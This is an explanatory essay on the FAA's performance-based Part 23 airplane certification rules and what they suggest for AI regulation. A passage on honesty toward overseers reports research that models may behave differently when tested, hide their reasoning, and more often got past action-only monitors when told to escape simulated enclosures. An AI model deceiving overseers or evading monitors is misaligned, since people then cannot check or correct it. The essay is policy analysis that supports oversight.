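# The FAA's performance-based small-airplane rules (Part 23) as a model for AI regulation

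## How the 2017 small-airplane rules work

Part 23 of the US federal aviation regulations (14 CFR Part 23) sets design safety requirements for airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a takeoff weight of up to 19,000 pounds. Before a company can manufacture a new model for use in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. To get one, a small airplane's design must meet the requirements in Part 23.

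Until 2017, most of those requirements were prescriptive rules that specified how a manufacturer had to design or test each part. A rewrite called Amendment 23-64, which took effect on August 30, 2017, made most of them performance-based, so they now state the required result and leave the method open. Manufacturers can take the method from technical standards that a private organisation writes and the FAA accepts. Proposals to regulate AI by setting safety goals in law and leaving the detail to technical standards have the same structure, which the small-airplane rules have used for nine years.

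### Why the FAA rewrote Part 23

The old Part 23 sorted airplanes by weight, number of passengers and type of engine. This made sense for a long time because light airplanes were also slow and simple. When manufacturers started to build light airplanes that were fast and complex, the FAA added stricter requirements, many of them borrowed from the rules for large transport airplanes (Part 25). But it kept the same categories, so some requirements meant for the fast, complex airplanes also applied to the simple ones. The FAA (2016) acknowledged in the preamble to the final rule that certifying a new small airplane had come to take excessive time and resources.

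The old rules also left gaps for novel designs. For example, they included requirements for nickel-cadmium batteries but none for lithium ones, as the FAA's *Part 23 Amendment 23-64 Implementation Procedures Guide* (2022) notes. *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, describes several workarounds the FAA had to choose from when a design did not fit the rules. The FAA could write a special condition, which is an extra requirement for one design with a novel feature. It could grant an exemption. Or it could find that a design that did not meet the letter of a rule had compensating features that made it equally safe. These workarounds took time, and their outcomes were uncertain. A committee that advised the FAA reported a prevailing view in industry that the only way to reduce the business risk of certification was to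 avoid novel designs. The committee also considered the prescriptive rules a major barrier to adding safety improvements to airplanes already in service.

That committee's work was one stage in an eight-year process. In 2008 the FAA and industry began a joint study, which recommended sorting airplanes by performance and complexity. It also recommended keeping the requirements in the regulation general and putting the means of meeting them in consensus standards. These are technical specifications that members of a private standards organisation write and vote on under agreed procedures. The committee, whose members came from manufacturers, trade associations and foreign aviation authorities, worked on these ideas from 2011 to 2013. In November 2013 Congress passed the Small Airplane Revitalization Act, which required the FAA to replace prescriptive rules with performance-based ones and to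 use consensus standards to clarify how a design could meet them.

The FAA published its proposal in March 2016, received 692 comments and issued the final rule on December 30, 2016. It delayed the effective date by eight months so that FAA and industry engineers could train for the new system. The rule assigns each airplane a certification level based on its number of passenger seats and a performance level based on its speed. A small, slow model might be "Level 2, Low Speed".

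### From a safety objective to a type certificate

The regulation itself now consists mainly of objectives. GAO gives the example of cockpit instruments. The FAA condensed 32 regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment into one, § 23.2610, which requires, roughly, that instrument markings be conspicuous and clearly indicate their function.

An objective that short is not detailed enough for an engineer to design from. Section 23.2010 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Accepted means of compliance*, therefore requires an applicant to comply with Part 23 using a means of compliance that the FAA has accepted, and to submit that means in a form the FAA finds acceptable. In its advisory circular on the section, the FAA (2017) defined a means of compliance as a detailed design standard that achieves the safety intent of the regulation if the applicant meets it. The FAA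 uses a separate term, method of compliance, for how the applicant will show that the design meets the standard, such as by flight test or analysis.

In an example from the FAA guide, § 23.2605 requires that crew members get timely information about any unsafe operating condition they are responsible for correcting. One accepted standard, F3061, turns part of this into a requirement for a takeoff warning system. The airplane must have one unless the manufacturer can show that no wrongly set lift or trim device would make the takeoff unsafe, and four further paragraphs specify what the system has to do. This is as prescriptive as anything in the old Part 23. The FAA intends it to be, and its guide calls for standards as detailed as the former regulations. The prescriptions have moved out of the regulation, where any change needs a formal rulemaking, and into documents that the FAA can accept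 or replace without one.

An applicant has a choice of documents, the most obvious being the standards of Committee F44 of ASTM International, a standards organisation. Manufacturers, the FAA and foreign regulators all sit on the committee. The FAA reviews each standard, sometimes changes it, and announces its acceptance in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The current list, the FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), took effect on November 18, 2026 and contains more than 40 standards. These are for traditional airplanes, so a novel design needs a fresh evaluation, and the FAA may have to modify the standards to suit it.

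An applicant with something new can also write its own means of compliance. If it is departing from an accepted standard, it identifies the parts it will not follow, proposes a replacement and explains why the replacement still meets the intent of the regulation. FAA specialists review the proposal, and the FAA warned applicants to allow extra time for this. The FAA keeps proposals confidential unless the applicants agree to share them. Once the FAA accepts a method, the applicant can use it again on later projects if the FAA finds that it suits the new design. Under the old system, the FAA had to use a special condition or a similar formal process each time.

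The remaining possibility is the old prescriptive text. The FAA guide accepts the text as of either amendment 23-62 or amendment 23-63, and the only difference it records between them concerns head-up displays, the transparent screens that show flight data in the pilot's line of sight. The FAA named amendment 23-62 in the final rule's preamble, whereas GAO, relying on FAA officials, named amendment 23-63. Amendment 23-63 was part of the FAA's *Revisions to Operational Requirements for the Use of Enhanced Flight Vision Systems* (2016), which came out 17 days before Amendment 23-64. The FAA's *Revisions to Operational Requirements for the Use of Enhanced Flight Vision Systems* (2017) then delayed the 2016 rule's effective date. This timing is probably why the preamble refers to the earlier text.

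The old text is not enough as a fallback for stalls and spins, flight in icing conditions, or technology that was unforeseen when it was written. It also contains mistakes in 22 sections, many of them wrong cross-references, which an applicant has to correct before using it.

A manufacturer may combine ASTM standards, sections of the old Part 23 and methods of its own, and sometimes it has little alternative. ASTM standard F3061 has no provisions on buoyancy, for example, so in its list the FAA directs seaplane manufacturers to three sections of the old Part 23 or to a method of their own. A manufacturer could use the old Part 23 for most of an airplane, an ASTM standard for its stall behaviour and its own proposal for an unusual fuel system.

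Once the applicant has chosen, certification goes roughly as follows:

1. The applicant and the FAA settle which regulations apply to the design.
2. The FAA accepts a means of compliance for each performance-based regulation. This step is new with Amendment 23-64.
3. The applicant draws up a plan and a checklist that match each regulation with its means of compliance and with the tests or analyses that will show compliance.
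4. The applicant produces the evidence, and FAA engineers, or people in industry whom the FAA has authorised for the purpose, decide whether the design complies.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate. The accompanying data sheet refers to a public summary of the standards used, minus anything proprietary.

A manufacturer that later changes its own design goes through a similar process for an amended type certificate. Anyone who wants to modify an existing airplane, including an outside company, can apply for a supplemental type certificate.

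An airplane designed to an ASTM standard still needs FAA certification. The FAA decides whether the standard is good enough and suits the project, and it remains responsible for determining that the design complies. As before 2017, it can delegate some findings of compliance to people in industry whom it has authorised, but when a method is new, it may limit them to making a recommendation.

Applicants also do not have to use ASTM standards. When the FAA proposed the rule, Abbott Aerospace argued that the standards would effectively be law, because they were the only realistic path to a certificate. Kestrel Aircraft objected to having a single private body write them. The FAA replied that it would accept methods from individuals, companies and other standards bodies, and that the old text would remain available to everyone. This is a good legal answer, and the old text gives conventional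 manufacturers a practical alternative. Abbott still had a point about incentives, because the FAA itself described accepted consensus standards as the fastest route, and using a new method takes longer.

### A worked example: castings

Castings are parts made by pouring molten metal into a mould. Two castings from the same mould can differ in strength because either may contain a hidden flaw. Aircraft designers allow for this with an extra margin, and the 2017 rewrite greatly changed how the FAA treats that margin.

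The extra margin comes on top of a basic one. Engineers determine the limit load, the greatest load they expect a part to bear in service, and multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure has to withstand without failing. If a cast hinge has a limit load of 1,000 pounds (an invented figure), its ultimate load is 1,500 pounds. The factor of 1.5 was in the old regulation, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2008) shows, and is still in the new one, at § 23.2230 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

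For the casting itself, old § 23.621 gave numbers. Suppose that failure of the hinge would prevent a safe landing, which makes it a critical casting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Casting factors*, the manufacturer could then choose between two combinations of strength and inspection:

| Minimum casting factor | Load the hinge must withstand | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1,875 pounds | Every casting by eye, by X-ray and by a magnetic-particle, penetrant or equivalent test |
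| 2.0 | 3,000 pounds | Every casting by eye and by an approved nondestructive test, which could drop to sampling if quality control and statistics supported it |

A manufacturer could make a part lighter if it inspected more, or inspect less if it made the part stronger. If it chose a casting factor below 1.5 for a critical casting, it also had to test three sample castings under load. Non-critical castings had a separate sliding scale. A visual inspection was enough at a factor of 2.0, and the factor could fall to 1.0 if the manufacturer bought the castings to a specification that guaranteed the properties of the metal.

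The new § 23.2265, in the eCFR, has none of these numbers and does not mention castings. The applicant must determine a special factor of safety for any part that has an uncertain critical design value, is likely to deteriorate before its normal replacement, or varies appreciably because of uncertainties in manufacturing or inspection. The factor must account for the type of application, the inspection method, the structural tests, the percentage of parts sampled, and the control of materials and processes. The applicant then multiplies the loads by the highest factor that applies.

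A company that casts hinges in the ordinary way can adopt old § 23.621 as its means of compliance and keep using a factor of 1.25. A company that makes the hinge by a process the old table did not cover, such as printing it from metal powder, can propose a factor supported by its own test data without waiting for the regulation to be rewritten. But the regulation no longer contains a number that would settle a disagreement. If the company thinks 1.3 is enough and the FAA engineer does not, they have to work it out from the evidence.

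The FAA kept some prescriptive requirements, including the factor of 1.5 and a factor of 1.33 for the pressure in pressurised cabins. It also left the sections on cockpit voice recorders and flight data recorders almost unchanged, although the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and several industry groups wanted performance-based versions. The FAA reasoned that accident investigators need the same data from every airplane, and that flexibility would have produced different data from different operators without any clear benefit.

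### What the new rules inherited

The FAA derived the new objectives from the old text by asking what each prescriptive rule was for. It explained in its advisory circular that the detailed design standards in that text would move into consensus standards or other documents that the FAA accepts.

A means of compliance, whoever writes it, must also maintain at least the level of safety that the former Part 23 provided. The new rules can be short because engineers can still use the old ones to interpret objectives that are often loose on their own. Air Tractor, a maker of agricultural airplanes, and the union that represents FAA engineers both complained of vague wording. The union asked how an engineer would recognise a good showing of compliance and defend the decision against a charge of unequal treatment. The FAA conceded that some requirements were "not tightly specified" but saw no need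 for tighter ones. It had published a table matching each new section with the old ones it replaced, and engineers could consult the old sections to see how much risk was acceptable.

That defence works best for familiar designs. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, was worried about unfamiliar ones. It pointed to a case in which it believed consensus standards had not adequately protected against catastrophic flutter, a violent vibration of the airframe. It also feared that FAA engineers would lack the guidance to judge new technology, as had happened with the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. The FAA answered that standards committees would give it access to experts from across the aerospace industry and beyond, and that its own specialists would still review what the committees produced.

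The FAA raised the level of safety in two areas, loss of control and icing, instead of preserving it. Manufacturers must now use design features that make an airplane less likely to depart from controlled flight in a stall. A manufacturer that wants approval for flight in supercooled large drops, an especially dangerous icing condition, must show that the airplane can operate safely in them. If the manufacturer accepts a ban on such flight, the airplane must still have a way to detect the drops and be able to avoid or leave them safely.

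These additions account for most of the benefit the FAA could estimate. The agency put the rule's total benefits at $27.8 million in 2015 dollars, against costs of $3.9 million. Safety improvements made up $17.9 million of the benefits, and savings in the certification process made up the other $9.9 million. Those figures include little of the value of letting manufacturers choose their own methods, because the FAA thought it could not effectively analyse such choices in advance, especially for technology that the old rules had never covered.

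## The case for writing AI rules the same way, and the problem of testing

The argument for regulating AI as the FAA regulates small airplanes rests on four claims:

1. AI methods change faster than legislatures can amend laws.
2. A safety objective stays valid for longer than any one method of meeting it.
3. Experts can update a technical standard without new legislation.
4. If companies may propose other methods, today's method does not become compulsory.

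Not all supporters of flexible AI rules accept all four, and they disagree most about who should write the standards. No published proposal appears to compare AI rules with Part 23 in detail, so the resemblance is structural.

### Who holds which claim

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of rules that quickly became outdated. Several governments wrote or proposed rules that applied only to models above a technical threshold. Companies then began to release reasoning models, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training. According to Ball, many of the thresholds would have missed these models, even though the models were plainly among the most capable in existence.

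Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) state the second claim best, in *From Principles to Rules*. One of their examples of a specific rule requires developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. But they cite research suggesting that developers may prevent harmful answers more effectively by intervening on a model's internal representations. Developers could not have switched to this newer method under a law containing that rule, as they could have if the law had instead required models to resist misuse.

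Schuett and colleagues only partly support leaving updates to experts. They agree that legislation is the slowest to change, but they warn that voluntary standards can also be slow when many parties have to reach consensus. In 2024 they thought that standards bodies, like legislators and regulators, knew too little to specify most AI safety practices. They preferred that regulators set broad principles and closely oversee the methods developers chose.

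Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up with AI, because government agencies adopt new technology late and Congress often underfunds them. Ball proposes a government commission that would license private bodies to write standards and certify developers that choose to join. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for damages) over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball would let the commission license several bodies with different methods so that no single method becomes compulsory.

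*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, gives government a much larger role. A handful of large developers would each publish a safety framework covering five areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. It could relax a technical requirement as safety science improved, but it could never reduce the margin of safety, much as a means of compliance under Part 23 must preserve the safety level of the old rules.

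ARI would eventually let accredited private examiners check whether a developer follows its own framework. Only the government could decide whether the framework is good enough, and passing the check would not protect the developer from lawsuits. The group also concedes that standards may lag behind a sudden danger. For such cases, it proposes an emergency order to halt development or use of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

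Part 23 falls between these two proposals. A private committee writes most of the detail, as Ball would like, but the FAA decides whether it is adequate, as ARI would like.

### Laws with the same structure

The closest legal parallel is the EU's AI Act of 2024. For high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, the Act states its requirements in general terms. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. European standards organisations write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

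The provisions on general-purpose models are even more like Part 23. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a company rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. A company that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, roughly as an airplane manufacturer does when it brings its own method to the FAA. The code came out in July 2025, and most of the large Western developers signed at least part of it. Meta refused, which left it to demonstrate compliance by alternative means.

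The standards for high-risk systems have taken longer. The Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A year later, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) still found no established method for producing the quantitative safety evidence the Act's assessments would need. So the EU wrote its objectives before anyone had an accepted way of meeting them. The FAA avoided this gap because manufacturers could use most of the old Part 23 to comply from the first day.

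The EU also checks less than the FAA does. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers as saying that companies largely certify their own high-risk AI systems, whereas the FAA remains responsible for determining whether each airplane design complies.

American state laws use outside standards more loosely. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, but it does not specify which standards are good enough. A Texas law passed the same year gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. ARI counts three state laws that require safety frameworks and complains that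 none of them guarantees an adequate one.

| | Who writes the detailed methods | Who decides whether they are adequate | What a company gains by complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 23 | ASTM committee or the applicant | FAA | A type certificate |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Drafters of the code, standards bodies or the company | European Commission | A way to show compliance; a legal presumption if it follows a harmonised standard |
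| ARI | The developer, above federal minimum standards | Federal regulator | No immunity from lawsuits |
| Ball | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies, under a government commission | Protection from tort claims over misuse by others |

### Two objectives compared

Some AI objectives would work well in this system. A good candidate is the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, for a fraction of what it cost to train. Suppose a regulator adopted this rule, which is invented:

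> A developer must protect the weights of a covered model against theft by a well-funded criminal group that has the help of one employee.

An accepted standard could then supply the numbers. It might require two people to approve any copying of the weights, and limit the servers that hold them to sending out 20 gigabytes of data a day. If the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 100 days to copy them, which gives the developer a good chance of noticing. A developer whose service has to send out more data could propose another safeguard, such as chips that decrypt the weights only inside the processor, so that a copied file is useless. The regulator's engineers would accept the alternative if they found that it stopped the same attacker, and the rule would not change.

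The regulator can also test the result. It can hire a team, give them the money, time and inside help that the rule describes, and see whether they can steal the weights. If they succeed, the developer has not met the rule. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the developer has met it, because real criminals may be more skilled, but at least everyone agrees on what a theft is.

Security rules can also draw on existing knowledge. A 2024 report from the research organisation RAND sorted potential thieves of model weights into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. Schuett and colleagues thought experts could already write moderately specific security requirements because national security agencies knew so much about sophisticated attackers, although attacks specific to AI were less well understood.

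Another objective might be that a model must not deceive the people who oversee it. The regulator would first have to distinguish deception from honest error and from role-play that the user asked for, which is difficult but perhaps manageable. It would be harder to find a test that a deceptive model would fail. A cast hinge carries the same load on a test rig as in an airplane, but a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. Overseers would therefore like to see how the model reached its answer as well as the answer.

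For now they often can, because many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this evidence is getting less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, tracks what it calls monitorability, or how well monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when a tester asks them to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster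 than they had expected.

A regulator could still write the objective into law. But if a company submitted a test for acceptance, the regulator would have no good way to tell whether a model that passed was honest or just good at passing the test.

### What aviation had and AI lacks

More generally, when an objective is vague, regulators of frontier AI can't fall back on decades of tested rules like those in the old Part 23. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that best practices for testing dangerous capabilities did not yet exist. The situation has improved since, but not enough to answer the objection. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI has progressed faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and AISI still hoped in October to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". *Flying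 blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) also calls for better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI.

The FAA went from specific rules to objectives, and American nuclear regulators made a similar move. Schuett and colleagues recommend that AI regulators go in the opposite direction, starting with principles and adding specific rules as good practices emerge. They point out that nuclear regulators began with more expertise than industry because the military had developed the technology, while in AI, companies hold most of the knowledge.

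AI also lacks an agreed level of safety. Levy and Perl explain that in aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. They found no major AI law or framework that sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Current models would have trouble meeting even a modest limit. Levy and Perl cite an experiment in which small changes to the format of a harmful request that kept its meaning switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time.

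General-purpose AI also has a wider range of uses than an airplane, whose designers can specify the speeds, weights and weather it has to cope with. Ball compares such AI to electricity or the telephone network, and argues that because intelligence is involved in everything people do, it is hard to name a misuse that a developer could not have foreseen. Ball uses this as an argument against tort liability, but it is just as much a problem for a regulator who wants to state in advance what a safe model does.

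Aviation has run into the same problem with its own AI. Its main software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace every line of critical code back to a requirement. They can't trace a neural network's behaviour this way because no one writes it line by line. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) quotes a European aviation report on this difficulty: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

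As a partial answer, Schuett and colleagues argue that it is much easier to judge whether a company's safety practice is adequate than to specify the right practice in advance. If so, a regulator can regulate by objectives long before it could write good rules. The argument is persuasive for weight security, where the regulator can test a company's defenses by attacking them. It is much less persuasive for deception, because judging the practice requires a test that doesn't exist.

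### Three ways around the problem

Levy and Perl would set the acceptable risk as a number. First, a public authority would decide how often a system may fail and over what range of inputs. Levy and Perl want the authority to make this value judgement openly instead of leaving it to engineers. A statistical test would then put an upper limit on the system's true failure rate, without looking inside the system.

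The test takes an input, such as a photograph of a road, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to those scores, after rescaling them if necessary, and calculates how likely a random alteration is to cause an error. It repeats this for a random sample of inputs and averages the results. On small collision-avoidance networks, where the exact values can be calculated, the estimates were within 1 percent of those values and took less than 16 minutes.

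Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error in the average. If each of *n* independent results lies between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is off by *t* or more is at most 2·exp(−2*nt*²). A tester needs about 18,400 samples to be 95 percent sure of being within one percentage point, and about 1.84 million to be within a tenth of a point. Ruling out rare failures takes many trials even under ideal conditions. A tester who sees no failures needs about three billion independent trials to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion.

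This approach suits systems with a narrow job, and Levy and Perl demonstrate it on automatic braking. It is harder to apply to a chatbot. The bell-curve assumption does not always hold, and they give language models faced with random typing errors as an example. They also exclude malicious attacks, because the method treats failures as random accidents. Testing more samples would not solve that problem, since someone trying to misuse a model searches for the inputs that work. It also would not help if a model behaves differently under test, because the samples would still be unrepresentative.

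Another option, which scholars call management-based regulation, is to regulate how a developer manages risk instead of what its model does. A developer might have to say which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards, test for those capabilities, specify the safeguards in advance, and stop if it cannot put them in place. Several companies adopted such policies voluntarily, and both California's law and ARI's blueprint build on the idea. An inspector can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, even if nobody knows how to prove that the model is safe.

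The weakness of management rules is that a company can faithfully follow a bad plan. ARI therefore separates the question of whether a developer follows its plan from the question of whether the plan is adequate. Management rules make compliance easy to check, but judging adequacy still depends on the science of testing. A regulator can at least compare developers' plans and raise the minimum to match the better ones.

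The remaining option is to monitor models after release. Models change much more often than airplane designs do. Ball notes that developers update theirs almost weekly, so an approval based on one version can soon be out of date. DO-330, aviation's standard for software tools, offers a precedent. As Zietsman describes it, a tool that changes must qualify again, but only for whatever the change affects. An AI rule could work similarly, with continuous monitoring to catch what the tests missed. Developers already commonly use one AI model to monitor another and block harmful actions.

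Monitoring would help with uses that nobody foresaw, but it has the same weakness as testing when used to enforce an objective. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. If models are also becoming harder to monitor, a regulator should not accept a weak test before release on the promise of good monitoring afterwards.

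### Which requirements fit now

The Part 23 approach suits an AI requirement when people agree on what counts as failure and a regulator can test for it independently. The security of model weights meets both conditions, as does the reliability of a narrow AI system in a known environment, once an authority has set the acceptable failure rate.

A performance-based rule could reasonably cover resistance to misuse too. Schuett and colleagues suggested that standards bodies could set a required level of robustness against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and let developers choose how to reach it. As with the rule on weights, the regulator would have to state how skilled the attackers are and how long they may try. It would also have to repeat the test as new attacks appear.

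Tests for dangerous capabilities fit less well because they can confirm a capability more reliably than they can rule it out. A model that helps a tester plan a working cyberattack clearly has the capability, but if the model does not help, the tester may have failed to elicit it. The company that built the model usually knows best how to do that. A regulator could accept a particular test as a minimum, but it should not treat a pass as proof that the capability is absent.

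Some requirements are better left prescriptive. Schuett and colleagues favour quite specific rules on what developers must report, and ARI would require developers to report quarterly figures on how much of their AI research is automated, and any major change within four business days. Like the FAA's flight recorder rules, these requirements are meant to produce comparable data from everyone.

Performance-based rules do not yet suit honesty towards overseers or the wider goal of keeping AI systems under human control. A law can still state these as objectives and require developers to test, disclose their results, allow outside examination and stop when the evidence looks bad. But a regulator that accepted a standard for them today would be certifying something it could not check. Until better tests exist, the regulator should treat compliance as evidence about the developer's conduct, and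 decide separately whether the remaining uncertainty is small enough to let the model be used.

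## Whether the FAA's rules have kept up with technology

FAA officials expected the new Part 23, issued in December 2016, to bring safety technology to market sooner and lower the industry's costs, according to General Aviation News' *FAA issues final rule overhauling airworthiness standards* (2016). The agency formally estimated that the undiscounted benefits would be about seven times the costs. Four years later, it still had no plan for checking whether that forecast had come true.

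### The first three years

GAO audited the new system between September 2019 and November 2020. It interviewed staff in four of the FAA's eight certification offices, which it picked because they handled 22 of the 29 projects then known to fall under the new rules. It also interviewed 13 companies and four associations. Its findings about speed come mostly from these interviews, because the FAA had set no performance measures for the new rules and could not reliably list every project under them.

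By July 28, 2020, almost three years after the rules took effect, the FAA had issued no type certificates under them. It was processing 11 applications for type certificates and had finished 11 supplemental certificates. Certifying a new design can take years under any rules, so the lack of type certificates is less bad than it looks. But manufacturers and FAA staff told GAO that certification could now take longer than before.

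One reason was that a single office had to do much more of the work. Under the old rules, engineers in the local certification offices approved designs and consulted the Small Airplane Standards Branch only in unusual cases. Under Amendment 23-64, the branch had to review every method of compliance the FAA had not already accepted. In April 2019 the FAA reassigned the person who coordinated its review of ASTM standards, and later gave the job to someone who already had other duties. From May 2018 to September 2020, the FAA neither accepted nor rejected any ASTM standard, while ASTM issued four updates. Officials also blamed the delay on how much ASTM had changed.

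This backlog created more work, because a manufacturer that wanted to use a newer ASTM standard had to ask the same branch to accept it for that project. One applicant told GAO that full approval of its means of compliance took two years.

The paperwork also grew. ASTM standards refer to one another, and a single FAA regulation can depend on paragraphs from several of them. The FAA had no document showing which paragraphs went with which regulation, so applicants had to work this out themselves. Staff at one office said an applicant had produced ten times the documentation the old rules would have required. This is one case, reported second-hand, but several applicants complained of the same problem.

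Some FAA staff and company representatives also checked proposed methods against the old prescriptive rules, in case relying on the new objectives had made them miss something. This was sensible, but it meant doing some of the work the old rules required in addition to the new work.

FAA staff foresaw another problem for companies that repair or modify other manufacturers' airplanes. When the regulation contained the design requirements, these companies could often tell how the manufacturer had complied. If the manufacturer now uses its own confidential method, they may not know whether a new part would undermine that method. A company that builds a product on another developer's AI model could face the same problem.

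The audit also found some benefits. The FAA had approved electronic cockpit displays to replace vacuum-driven instruments, which are more likely to fail and cost more to maintain. Manufacturers and FAA staff generally supported the new approach, and many expected the early problems to ease with experience.

### Improvements since the audit

There is some evidence that they were right. GAO has since closed all seven of its recommendations as implemented. In March 2022 the FAA published a table linking each regulation to the relevant ASTM standards. It published a guide for staff that June, nearly five years after the rules took effect. The FAA later assessed its staffing needs and began to record which projects fell under the new rules. In April 2026 it gave GAO material that addressed the last recommendation, on how staff should document concerns during a review.

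In March 2025 the FAA also gave GAO an analysis reporting that approval times under the new rules had fallen. This supports the argument that poor staffing and guidance caused the early delays, rather than performance-based rules as such. But GAO's account gives no figures, and the decline is only among applications under the new rules. It does not show that certification is faster than it was under the old rules, or that the promised savings have been achieved.

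The FAA also found that it had not issued any special conditions or exemptions for airplanes under the new rules. This is weak evidence of success, because a broad objective leaves few gaps for a special condition to fill. The FAA still has to decide how a novel design can meet the objective, but it now does so when reviewing the means of compliance. A better measure would be how long those reviews take compared with issuing special conditions under the old rules.

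The FAA acknowledged that very few airplanes certified under the new rules were in service. It expected to wait quite some time before it could compare their safety trends with those of older designs.

### How often the FAA updates the standards

The FAA accepts ASTM standards in batches. ASTM publishes a top-level specification, F3264, which lists the other standards, and the FAA accepts a particular edition of it, usually with changes. It has done so six times:

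| FAA acceptance | Edition of F3264 | Approximate months since previous acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| May 11, 2018 | 2017 | First acceptance |
| September 22, 2020 | 2019 | 28 |
| March 11, 2022 | 2021 | 18 |
| May 29, 2024 | 2023 | 27 |
| May 20, 2025 | 2024 | 12 |
| November 18, 2026 | 2025 | 18 |

There is no sign of a missing notice in the publication record. GAO confirms the long gap after 2018, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Specification for Normal Category Aeroplanes Certification* lists editions from November 2019, August 2021 and January 2023, with none in between. The FAA has accepted all three, as well as the 2024 and 2025 editions.

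The average gap is about 20 months, part of which ASTM spent preparing the next edition. The FAA itself took about 11 months for the 2019 edition, 7 for 2021, 17 for 2023 and 12 for 2025. Project approvals may have become faster, but the FAA has not become steadily faster at accepting standards.

Accepting new editions of the standards is still much faster than rewriting the regulation. The last rewrite took eight years from the first joint study to the final rule, and the FAA has accepted six editions of the standards in about the same time. Manufacturers also do not always have to wait for a notice. According to the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020), purely editorial changes to an accepted standard need no new acceptance, and a manufacturer can ask to use a newer technical revision on its own project, though this requires another individual review.

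Some problems have lasted through several updates. In 2020 the FAA found errors in the tables showing which ASTM requirements applied to which types of airplane. It rejected all the tables and told manufacturers to settle the matter with the standards branch. In November 2026 the FAA was still rejecting such tables in several standards, and its specialists still decided which requirements applied.

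### Electric airplanes and air taxis

Frequent updates help a manufacturer only if the standards cover what it wants to build. The first batch of standards did not cover everything even on an ordinary airplane. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018) warned that it lacked provisions for a runaway powered trim system, in which a motor keeps moving a control surface when the pilot needs it to stay still. Manufacturers could fill that gap with the old Part 23, but the old rules often had no provisions for new technology.

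ASTM's standards are also meant to lag somewhat behind technology. Its *Standard Specification for Normal Category Aeroplanes Certification* (2025) lists only standards that the committee considers "mature enough for general application". The FAA can be more cautious. The 2025 edition includes one standard for electric propulsion and another for the electrical systems of electric and hybrid airplanes, but the FAA has not accepted either for general use. A manufacturer may propose them for a particular project, and the FAA decides whether they are suitable. The standard for electrical systems dates from 2019, so manufacturers of electric airplanes have had a consensus standard for seven years without being able to rely on the FAA accepting it.

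The FAA has made more progress on lithium batteries, which the old rules did not cover. Its November 2026 list includes an ASTM standard for installing rechargeable ones. The FAA accepted it with several changes, one of which requires a video of a particular battery test. The list also includes a standard for protecting aircraft systems from electronic intrusion, which the FAA accepted unchanged. In both cases the FAA could add detailed requirements for a newer problem without amending Part 23, as the system is meant to allow.

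Air taxis, which are small, usually electric aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings, have been harder to fit in. When the FAA accepted its second batch of standards in 2020, a manufacturers' group predicted that this would help bring such aircraft into service, according to *Manufacturers praise FAA action on standards*, a report by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. But in its notice, the FAA gave vertical takeoff as an example of a novel design that might fall outside the standards and need its own means of compliance. The FAA repeated the warning in *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2024) and in a 2025 notice with the same title.

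In 2022 the FAA decided to certify winged air taxis as a special class of aircraft instead of as Part 23 airplanes. The FAA sets requirements for each special-class design and can borrow from Part 23 and other regulations where they fit. The performance-based objectives are therefore still useful, but manufacturers no longer have a single set of rules that they know will apply.

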